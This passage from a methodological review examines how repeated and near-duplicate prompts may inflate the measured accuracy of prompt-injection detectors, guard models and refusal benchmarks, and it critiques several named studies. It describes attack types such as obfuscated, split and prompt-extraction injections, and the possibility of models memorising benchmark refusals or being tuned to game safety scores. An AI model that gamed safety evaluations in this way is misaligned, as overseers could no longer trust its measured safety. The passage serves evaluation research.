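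When both prompts in a pair are in the training data, the classifier has to learn what distinguishes them. Zheng and colleagues used this idea to build StepGuard's training data. They generated recordings in which an agent takes an unsafe action, then kept the beginning of each and generated two new endings in which the agent refuses or finds a safe alternative. They also added harmless recordings that used the same tools. With equal amounts of training data, including these harmless recordings raised F1 on TS-Bench-Harm from 69.2% to 75.2%.

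Removing near-duplicates without checking their labels can undo this benefit. A harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic may have similar embeddings, so a filter can delete the harmless prompt and leave the classifier with only the harmful example. For training data, it is safer to remove near-duplicates only when their labels match. For evaluation, a grouped split can keep both prompts together in either the training set or the test set, so that memorising one cannot raise or lower the score on the other.

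## Safety classifiers retrained with related prompts held out

Researchers can count repeated prompts to find the most they could inflate a score, but to measure the actual inflation, they have to retrain the classifier without them. Few have done this for near-duplicates of safety prompts. More often, researchers hold out something larger, such as a whole dataset or type of attack. Accuracy often falls sharply when they do, but the removal of repeated prompts is only one possible cause.

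### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include jailbreaks, prompt injections and direct requests for dangerous help. The harmless ones are mostly everyday questions, writing tasks and company emails. The study appeared in February 2026, and a later revision covers four language models.

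The classifiers were activation probes. Fomin recorded a language model's activations at or near the end of each prompt and trained a logistic regression on them to label prompts as harmful or harmless. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation put prompts from every dataset in both the training and test data. For leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password-guarding instructions, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

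| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap may be a slip, since the two AUCs differ by 16.9 points. The others match apart from rounding.

A smaller training set cannot explain the drop, because LODO leaves out at most a seventh of the prompts in each round, compared with a fifth in cross-validation.

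The way the AUC is calculated may explain some of the drop. A dataset with only harmful or only harmless prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 probes. Those probes trained on different data, so a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold for separating harmful from harmless prompts ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The pooled AUC can therefore fall even if each probe ranks the prompts in its own test dataset well. This affects cross-validation less because its five probes train on nearly the same mix of data.

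The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, without having trained on that dataset. It caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With the smallest Qwen model, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

### How the source can give away the label

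Of the 17 datasets, six contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones. These 11 datasets supply 61% of the prompts. If a classifier can identify which of them a prompt came from, it can predict the label from that alone.

Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret password from a chat model, is an extreme case. Every Mosscap prompt includes the same system message, which gives the model the password and tells it not to reveal the password. A probe trained on Mosscap can label new Mosscap prompts correctly by detecting that message, whatever the user writes. If Mosscap is held out, the probe's training data contains no labelled examples of the message.

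The datasets' published sizes and label shares imply that a classifier using only this shortcut, knowing just which dataset each prompt came from, would be right about 90% of the time if it gave each prompt the more common label in its dataset. If it ranked prompts by the share of harmful prompts in their dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97.

The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its input came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activations that the main probes used, accuracy was 89.1%.

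These results show that the probes could have used source identity, but it is harder to show that they did. Fomin looked for features whose weight in a sparse-autoencoder probe depended on a single dataset. For each feature *j*, the calculation compares its weight in the full probe, *w*, with its weight when dataset *i* is left out:

retention of feature *j* = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*(without *i*) / *w*(full).

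A feature counted as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with Llama and 44% were with Gemma. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. But removing the 14 features barely changed the LODO score, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguished the datasets lowered the probe's accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. If the probe had used the distinguishing directions only to identify a prompt's source, removing them should have improved accuracy, so they apparently also carry information about harmfulness. Six other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed LODO accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

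Recognising a prompt's source also cannot explain the drops on datasets that contain both classes. About half the prompts in one such dataset, jayavibhav, are harmful, so knowing that a prompt came from it is almost no help in predicting the label. Yet the Llama probe scored 94.5% on jayavibhav's test portion after training on the rest of it, and 69.1% on the dataset when it was left out of training. The probe may instead have learned how jayavibhav's attacks are phrased or what its labellers counted as an attack, or it may have memorised prompts that recur in the test portion.

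### Does the gap grow with the reported score?

The four language models' apparent AUCs are too close together, all within 0.3 points of each other, to test whether the overestimate grows with accuracy. When every apparent score is close to 1, the gap is roughly 1 minus the LODO AUC, so it depends almost entirely on how well a probe handles new datasets. The model with the highest apparent AUC had the smallest gap, though this is weak evidence.

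The apparent scores vary more across datasets. For each of the six datasets with an official test portion, Fomin reports the Llama probe's accuracy on that portion and its accuracy when the whole dataset was held out.

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Test accuracy (%) | LODO accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Repeats needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 | 98% |
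| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 | 95% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 | 36% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 | 81% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 | 82% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 | 11% |

Fomin did not fit a line to these figures. A simple regression of the gap on test accuracy gives a slope of +0.64, which would mean that the gap grows with accuracy, but the slope is −1.49 without deepset.

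Deepset's test portion has only 116 prompts, so the standard error of its accuracy is almost 4 points. It is also the only dataset with a test accuracy below 94%, so it strongly influences the line. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −1.0 to 2.3 with all six datasets and from about −8.7 to 5.7 without deepset. Both intervals include zero, so the gap could grow, shrink or stay the same as accuracy rises.

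The two accuracy columns also come from different prompts. For Mosscap, test accuracy comes from 27,728 prompts in the official test portion, and LODO accuracy from a separate pool of 10,114. If one set is harder than the other, the gap partly reflects that difference in difficulty. Random error in test accuracy also pushes the slope upwards, as it could have in the EEG regression.

### How much of the gap could be repetition

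Leaving out a dataset removes its near-duplicates from the training data, but also its templates, writing style and often its type of attack. The gap therefore does not measure the inflation from repeats.

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the share of test prompts that would have to be repeats to produce the whole gap. If the probe labels every repeated prompt correctly and is as accurate on the other test prompts as on a dataset it has never seen, this share is the gap divided by the LODO error rate (100 minus the LODO accuracy). For jayavibhav, that is 25.4/30.9, or 82%.

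For repeated prompts to explain the large gaps on four of the datasets, between 81% and 98% of the test prompts would need a repeat in training. That much repetition is conceivable for Mosscap, whose source contains 224,000 attempts at much the same task, but it seems unlikely for all four. A lower rate would explain much less of the gap. If half of jayavibhav's test prompts had a repeat and the probe got all of those right, the inflation would be 5.5 points, about a fifth of the gap.

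Fomin checked for duplicates only between datasets and found 10.5% exact duplicates, all of them harmless prompts shared by wholly harmless datasets. No harmful prompt appeared in two datasets. According to Fomin, the overlap causes leakage that improves cross-validation results, LODO eliminates this leakage, and removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.

This reasoning is inconsistent. If only the cross-validation score benefited from the duplicates, removing them would lower that score and narrow the gap. But when LODO holds out one of two harmless datasets that share a prompt, the copy in the other stays in training with the correct label. Removing the copies could therefore lower the LODO score and widen the gap, as Fomin expects, but for the opposite reason. The study has no run without the duplicates, so the prediction is untested.

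The audit does not count repeats within a single dataset, which are the ones most likely to inflate the cross-validation score. It reports an average embedding similarity of 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different datasets. A shared style or topic could produce that difference even if no requests were repeated.

LODO scores can be too high if two datasets contain related requests. In another test, Fomin left whole categories of attack out of training. Combined accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when each was left out separately and 44.6% when both were left out at once. Near-duplicates may account for some of the 26.5-point difference because HarmBench drew partly on AdvBench, but the two also share a style of short, direct requests. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about 1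 point more than leaving out one dataset.

### New wording and new types of attack

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) comes closer to separating familiar text from familiar types of attack. Its dataset has 5,441 synthetic prompts, most of which combine one of 12 task templates, such as a request for a summary, with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. The inserted instruction may be harmless, such as a request to correct a date, or an attack, such as a demand to reveal the system's hidden instructions.

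Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to recognise the attacks. With a random split, the model labelled 100% of the test prompts correctly. Of those prompts, 70.1% began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

For a harder test, Akhi used documents, attack lines and harmless instructions that did not appear in training. The test also included three types of attack missing from the training data: obfuscated attacks, attacks split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%.

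Most of the errors came from the new types of attack. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught only 18.2% of the 300 obfuscated attacks, and these misses made up about four fifths of its errors. It caught every attack of the two types that come with a document, although the documents and the attack lines were new. When Akhi added 24 examples of obfuscated and split attacks to the training data, performance on the subset used to test this change rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

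For the two attack types that come with a document, familiar documents and attack lines did not measurably raise the detection rate. But the experiment could not have shown much inflation, because the classifier also detected all the new versions. Akhi also does not report holding out the 12 task templates, so the test prompts may still have shared their opening words with training prompts.

Holding out a group of prompts can also be a weaker test than it seems if closely related groups remain in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a classifier tested on one type of jailbreak at a time, with that type excluded from training. Its performance was near perfect on three types from the same broader family, but when each was held out, the other two were still in the training data.

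Some detectors still perform well when researchers change several things at once. *The Model's Tell* (2026) reports testing a detector for attacks that try to extract confidential text from a model's context. The detector's F1 was at least 0.903 for every model tested, even when both the confidential text and the attack templates were new.

### A split grouped by near-duplicates

Researchers can estimate how much near-duplicates inflate a classifier's score by comparing ordinary cross-validation with a grouped version, keeping everything else the same. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) did this in *Gate AI* for a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, using 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. Both work for Constellation Network, which sells the detector.

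The grouped version puts two prompts in the same fold if MinHash estimates that the Jaccard similarity between their sets of five-character sequences is at least about 0.8. Goehausen and Sousa define the difference in F1 between the two versions as their measure of leakage, but they report neither its value nor how many prompts had a near-duplicate. The published F1 of 97.4% comes from the version that ignores near-duplicates, so it includes whatever inflation they cause.

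The comparison would in any case miss many repeats. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their method does not link heavily reworded or translated prompts. Even a small edit can prevent a link between short prompts. A 50-character prompt contains 46 five-character sequences. Replacing one five-letter word in the middle changes nine of them, so the two versions share 37 sequences out of 55, a similarity of 0.67, and would usually count as unrelated. The grouped split would probably put many of the reworded repeats in AdvBench, one of the 16 benchmarks, in different folds.

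Goehausen and Sousa also concluded from a random-label control that the detector was not exploiting repeated rows, but this control cannot detect leakage. They shuffled the correct labels, compared the detector's existing predictions with the shuffled ones, and got an AUC of 0.5146, close to chance. Any detector would score near 0.5 on this test, even one that had memorised every prompt, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the predictions.

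Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), a blog post about the same evaluation, describes the control differently, as retraining the detector's final stage from scratch on shuffled labels. That would be a more demanding test, but it would still miss near-duplicates if each prompt received its own random label. Two versions of a request would often get different labels, so memorising one would not help with the other.

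The made-up categories in the EEG experiment avoided this problem because all the responses to a picture kept the same meaningless label. Researchers could run an equivalent control for prompts by giving every version of a request the same random label, retraining the classifier, and testing it on a random split. A score above chance would show that the classifier can recognise repeated requests.

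The blog post also reports a pooled LODO F1 of 94.6%, 2.8 points below the cross-validated score. This gap is much smaller than those in Fomin's study, but F1 and AUC are on different scales. Attacks are so common in these benchmarks that flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 84.4%. Constellation Network says it retrained only the final stage for this test, so earlier stages of the detector may have learned from the held-out benchmark.

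These studies do little to measure how much near-duplicate safety prompts inflate test scores. Neither does the retraining of StepGuard, which removed examples with similar tools but kept those with similar instructions.

### Instruction patterns and trigger words

A probe can also fail on new datasets because it has learned how harmful prompts are usually written. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with activation probes on several language models. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, so knowing which dataset a prompt came from was enough to know its label.

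When the test prompts came from the same two datasets, 14 probes on seven language models scored between 98.8% and 100%. On new datasets, the probes labelled 79% to 95% of harmless prompts correctly but caught only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. As in Fomin's comparison of language models, the scores on the original datasets were too similar to predict which probes would do badly on new ones.

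Much simpler classifiers also did well on familiar datasets. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers using only counts of words and short phrases, and most scored above 95%. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 defences and found that simple baselines could also compete with many of the more advanced methods on unfamiliar data.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts correctly, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their harmless meaning, accuracy rose from 20.6–36.5% to 82.7–100%. Wang and colleagues concluded that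 the probes relied on the form of the instructions.

Item identity could have contributed to this result. Each edited prompt is paired with a harmful original, so a probe that had memorised the original in training would wrongly flag the edited version. Many of the originals appear to have been in the training data. Accuracy on the edited HarmBench prompts takes values such as 24.5% and 36.5%, which are possible with all 200 prompts but not with the 40 that a one-fifth test portion would contain. If all 200 were tested, about four fifths of them had their original in training.

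Rephrasing a prompt makes it less similar both to its original and to harmful prompts in general, so results on rephrased prompts could reflect either change. Testing the probes only on edited prompts whose originals they had not trained on would separate the two explanations.

The probes' failure on new datasets does not depend on such pairs, and neither does their failure on XSTest's harmless but alarming-looking prompts, 40% to 80% of which they flagged as harmful. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models labelled at least 96.5% correctly on each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore recognise harmful requests that the probes trained on their activations had missed.

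## Released guard models and chat models tested on new prompts

Developers who release a guard model usually keep some of its training data private, so outsiders cannot split the data differently and retrain. Outsiders can instead write new prompts and compare the model's scores on these with its scores on public ones. A model that memorised public prompts should do worse on the new ones. But a model may also do worse because the new prompts are harder, or because the new set has a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

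### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten scored lower on the new prompts.

| Guard model | New prompts (%) | Public prompts (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 33.8 | 91.0 | 57.2 |
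| WildGuard-7B | 41.5 | 87.1 | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 46.9 | 84.8 | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 27.6 | 66.2 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 24.1 | 64.8 | 40.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 51.0 | 60.9 | 9.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 29.7 | 57.5 | 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.7 | 56.2 | 6.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 24.8 | 51.1 | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-7B | about 10 | about 41 | about 31 |

Young gives exact pairs for only nine guards. The figures for LlamaGuard-7B follow from its overall accuracy of 38.0% and a chart that shows a gap of about 31 points.

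Qwen3Guard had both the highest public score and the largest gap. Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot prove contamination. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B had the smallest gaps, so Young suggests that either may be a better choice where new attacks are likely.

### How the mix of prompts creates a gap

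Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are harmful. The public set has far more harmless prompts, though the paper's counts are inconsistent. The listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total of 1,445. The reported accuracies fit the smaller total, with about 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in the public set.

A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore do better on the public set. Suppose a guard labels 98% of harmless prompts and 20% of harmful prompts correctly, whichever set they come from. Its accuracies are

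public: (500 × 98% + 800 × 20%) / 1,300 = 50%

new: (10 × 98% + 135 × 20%) / 145 = 25%.

The gap is 25 points, although the guard has memorised nothing and the new prompts are no harder.

The mix of harmless and harmful prompts alone produces a gap of about 0.32 times the difference between a guard's accuracy on harmless prompts and its accuracy on harmful ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B labelled 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful prompts correctly, so the mix accounts for about 24 points of its 26-point gap. The mix also accounts for about 30 of LlamaGuard-7B's 31 points and about 20 of ShieldGemma-9B's 28. It accounts for only about 3 of Qwen3Guard's 57 points, because Qwen3Guard did well on both kinds of prompt overall.

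Young's figures are detailed enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard flagged in each set. The estimates below assume that each guard was as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates for new prompts could be off by up to about 7 points.

| Guard model | Public harmful prompts caught (%) | New harmful prompts caught (%) | Drop (points) | Errors on harmless prompts (%) |
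|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91 | 30 | 61 | 9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 84 | 38 | 46 | 8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 83 | 44 | 39 | 12 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59 | 50 | 9 | 36 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50 | 49 | 2 | 34 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 49 | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49 | 23 | 26 | 6 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 34 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 22 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

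Some drops differ by a point from the rounded figures.

A guard can have a small gap and still perform poorly. One that flagged half of all prompts at random would score 50% on both sets and have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B caught about half of the new harmful prompts but misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. WildGuard caught 38% of the harmful prompts and misclassified 8% of the harmless ones, which is arguably better.

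Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may also have often failed to give a verdict. Young reports that it labelled 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and let 12.5% through. On the remaining 38% or so, it apparently gave an answer that the scoring program could not read as "safe" or "unsafe". Young found that in 11.1% of cases the model replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

### Whether the gap grows with the public score

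A simple regression of the gap on public accuracy gives a slope of 0.62 for the ten guards (95% interval 0.05 to 1.19). The gap is calculated from public accuracy, so this regression has the same problem as the one in the EEG study. The table also gives the slopes from regressing the gap on the average of the two scores and on the new score.

| Gap regressed on | All prompts (accuracy) | Harmful prompts only (share caught) |
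|---|---|---|
| Public score | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| New score | −0.40 | 0.24 |

Across all prompts, the sign of the slope depends on the measure, so the data do not show that better guards have larger gaps. For harmful prompts alone, all three slopes are positive, as they were for the EEG decoders. But with only ten guards, several from the same families, the estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the slope on the new score runs from −0.90 to 1.38.

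Even a clear positive slope would not be evidence of memorisation. If the new prompts were so hard that every guard caught about 30% of them, a guard that caught 90% of the public ones would lose 60 points and a guard that caught 50% would lose 20, giving a slope of 1 without any leakage. A guard that catches few public prompts, such as LlamaGuard-7B, also can't drop by many points.

### Other differences between the old and new prompts

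Qwen3Guard caught 91% of the public harmful prompts but only 30% of the new ones, and the mix of prompts does not explain the drop. Memorisation alone could explain it only if Qwen3Guard had memorised about 87% of the public harmful prompts, assuming they were otherwise as hard as the new ones.

The public prompts were probably easier than the new ones. Young wrote most of the new prompts to look like ordinary business, research or customer-service questions, whereas many public prompts ask openly for something harmful. Difficulty also varies widely among the public collections. Across the ten guards, the error rate was 57% on one public collection of jailbreaks and 55% on another, but 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench. These differences are at least about half as large as Qwen3Guard's drop, even though all of these prompts are public.

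Some of the new prompts may not be harmful by the guards' own standards. One of Young's borderline examples is "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?", and the error figures imply that a guard was expected to block such prompts. Another example asks a shop to ignore its returns policy. A guard trained to detect violence or weapons could reasonably classify both as harmless. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their standard may still have differed from the policies the guards were trained on.

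To separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty, researchers would need new prompts that resemble the public ones in subject, style and difficulty and include the same share of harmless prompts. They could then test guards known to have trained on the public prompts alongside guards that had not.

### A detector that scored 1.000 and 0.000

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop in a comparison of its own detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks with several existing ones. The existing detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a private set of 50 prompts but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 behaviours, half of which are harmful. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

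A simpler explanation is that protectai-v2's developers built it to detect prompt injection. The 50 prompts included injections, but JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours are mostly plain requests, such as one for a phishing email, and contain no injected instructions. An injection detector should not flag them, and protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Another specialised detector, trained on a collection of jailbreaks, flagged 8% of the harmful requests and 9% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model given the same task, flagged 91% of the harmful requests and 8% of the harmless ones.

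Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the perfect score, because a language model generated the 50 prompts for the study and protectai-v2 probably did not train on them. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the generated prompts may resemble well-known public attacks, which could have made them easy. New prompt injections worded differently from the public ones would better test whether protectai-v2 relies on memory.

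Protectai-v2's F1 of 0.000 also makes the model look worse than it is, because F1 depends on the threshold. Its AUC was 0.600, so it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones slightly more often than chance. The paper describes its JailbreakBench scores as the best F1 at any threshold, but this one cannot be, because flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.667 when half of them are harmful.

GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 prompts to 0.71 on JailbreakBench. The 0.92 was the best result from trying different thresholds on the same 50 prompts, so tuning on the test set probably explains part of the drop. At the default threshold, F1 was about 0.77.

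### Chat models on newly generated requests

The closest counterpart for chat models is a comparison by Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) in *SSP-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests based on documented AI incidents, then compared how safely chat models responded to these requests and to those in existing public benchmarks.

Across the 14 chat models in their main table, the average share of safe responses was 95.4% on the public benchmarks and 82.0% on the new requests. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Gemini 3 and Llama 3.3-70B scored 27 to 42 points lower on the new requests, while four other models scored higher. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest public score, 85.6%, but scored 99.1% on the new requests.

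A regression of the gap on the public score gives a slope of 1.1, or −1.5 without Qwen3.5-27B, and both 95% intervals include zero. Thirteen of the 14 public scores lie between 92% and 99.3%, too narrow a range to show a trend.

The new requests are harder by design, which could explain the drops without memorisation. Deniz and colleagues tested candidates on a panel of older open models and preferred requests on which many of the models failed or the models disagreed. They also favoured requests that differed from the public ones. The new set may be especially hard for models related to those on the panel, such as Llama 3.3-70B.

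The public score also combines two kinds of test. Seven benchmarks measure whether a model responds safely to harmful requests, and two measure whether its text contains harmful language. The ranking by combined public score had almost no relation to the ranking on the new requests (Kendall's tau of −0.016, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). With only the seven refusal benchmarks, tau rose to 0.67, so models that did well on public refusal tests tended to do well on the new requests too. If contamination raised the public scores, it did not raise them unevenly enough to eliminate this relation.

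Deniz and colleagues also compared public and new sets of harmless prompts that look risky. All 14 models answered more of the new prompts, averaging 93% compared with 86% of the public ones. The models therefore refused less often on both the harmful and harmless new sets. One possible reason is that the new prompts used less alarming language. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench contain unusually many openly alarming words and phrases, which real attackers would probably avoid. A model that reacts to such language would refuse more public prompts of both kinds, whether or not it had seen them in training.

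Refusal rates can differ just as much between existing collections. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 collections of requests for malicious code and concludes that refusal rates from different collections are not directly comparable. It cites Young and Moody's own unpublished tests, in which 13 coding models refused requests for information about malicious software much more often than matching requests for working code. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points across models.

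Paraphrases would give a more direct test because they keep the request the same. For general-knowledge questions, *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) deliberately trains models on benchmark items, then tests them on paraphrases of those items and on unseen items from the same benchmark. An equivalent experiment for refusal would need a second model that had not trained on the original requests, since new wording can change a model's response even if it has memorised nothing. No study discussed here reports that comparison for a released chat model, so there is little direct evidence of how much contamination raises refusal scores.

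### Refusal benchmarks as training targets

Training on the test questions is clearly a mistake for a mathematics test, but less clearly so for a refusal test, because developers are supposed to train models to refuse harmful requests. A model trained to refuse a particular request for bomb-making instructions will refuse it more often, which improves safety.

Whether training on these 440 requests counts as leakage depends on what the developer claims. The score is not misleading if the claim is only that the model refuses these requests. But published refusal rates usually serve to support the broader claim that the model refuses requests of this kind, including ones it has not seen, and repeated requests can inflate the score as evidence for that.

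Researchers use different standards for separating training data from test data. *HARC* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, reports that one training set shared topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompts, and treats this as enough separation. A check for exact matches would miss reworded copies.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) discloses that its training data included 37 of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark that covers 44 categories of risk. The overlap cannot have had much effect on the best result, a compliance rate close to zero. For example, if a model complied with nine of the 440 requests (2%), and all nine were among the 403 it had not trained on, its compliance rate on those 403 would be 2.2%. The researchers also tested their models on XSTest's harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on SORRY-Bench.

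*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) deliberately uses benchmarks as training data. Its largest training set contains 267 SORRY-Bench requests and 533 public requests from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. The test set contains 100 other requests from each benchmark. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category, so on average about six from each category were in the training set and two in the test set.

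The researchers separated the two sets by identification number, which prevents exact reuse of an entry but not near-duplicates. The result measures how well the training carries over to other requests from the same benchmarks, which may be easier than requests from elsewhere. They also disclose that they evaluated earlier versions on the same test requests, so those results may have influenced later decisions.

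### Checking whether a model can reproduce test items

Auditors can also look for test items in a model's output instead of comparing scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an audit published in November 2026, did this with four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained as chat assistants. The auditors gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test.

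A test item counted as leaked only if a single generated item contained the complete question, any answer options or context, and the reference answer. The auditors ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. They also excluded anything that appeared in the input. By this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval and 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

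The rule rarely produces false alarms, but it misses items that a model has only partly memorised. The auditors also warn that matches on the WinoGrande benchmark can occur because its questions come in near-identical pairs.

The auditors calculate an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked item as wrong, to see how much of a model's score comes from those items. This lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last. However, the score also penalises a model for leaked items it could have answered without memorising them. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the items were not leaked, so it answered about 97% of those correctly. Its original score of 98.6% is a little over 1 point higher, which gives an estimate of the inflation. The same calculation gives about 5 points for the mathematics test GSM8K. The true inflation could be larger,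 since ERNIE may have trained on the remaining items too.

None of the audit's 20 benchmarks concerns safety, and the method would need changes to work on refusal benchmarks. Refusal benchmarks have no reference answer to match, and a standard refusal would fit thousands of prompts, so auditors would have to rely on the prompt alone. They would also need to examine later training, when developers teach models to refuse. A chat model might decline to write out harmful prompts even if it had memorised them.

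### Hidden prompt sets

Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train on them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with a secret test set, built by MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, drawn at random from one pool and divided equally between a practice set and the secret official set. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can add to the official set to check for overfitting.

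The rules limit what developers may do with this information. MLCommons can exclude a system if its developer uses techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as tuning it to selectively refuse topics in the hazard categories. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons also keeps details of the automatic grader secret, because a developer could otherwise use the grader as a guard model and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

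This design avoids the main problem with Young's comparison. Two random samples from the same pool should have nearly the same difficulty and mix of prompts, so a model that did clearly better on the practice set would probably have benefited from access to it. With 12,000 prompts in each set and unsafe responses to 5% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points if the prompts were independent, so the comparison could detect an inflation of less than a point.

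Comparing scores on the practice and official prompts could still miss some leakage. Ghosh and colleagues allowed suppliers to write several variants of one seed prompt, provided they were not essentially the same, and a random draw can put one variant in the practice set and another in the official set. Training on the practice prompts would then raise the official score too, narrowing the gap between the two scores. The grader also complicates the comparison because MLCommons trained it on responses to practice prompts, and it may grade those more accurately than responses to official prompts.

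The prompts also become less secret with use, because testing a model through its developer's online service sends them to the developer. Ghosh and colleagues list this risk in their own review of what could go wrong. Even a small leak could affect the highest grade, "Excellent", which allows unsafe responses to at most about 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000. A model with 24 unsafe responses could reach it by memorising refusals to 12 of the prompts it had failed.

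Ghosh and colleagues left the results out of their report because MLCommons may update them, so the report does not show whether any model does better on the practice set than on the official one.

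## How a repeated prompt differs from a repeated brain recording

None of the safety-classifier studies described so far separates familiar requests from unseen ones as cleanly as the EEG experiment separates familiar pictures from unseen ones. In the EEG experiment, inflation rose by about 0.26 points for each extra point of apparent accuracy. That figure may not apply to safety classifiers, because a repeated prompt differs from a repeated brain recording in several ways, some of which should make inflation larger and others smaller.

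### Copies, paraphrases and noisy recordings

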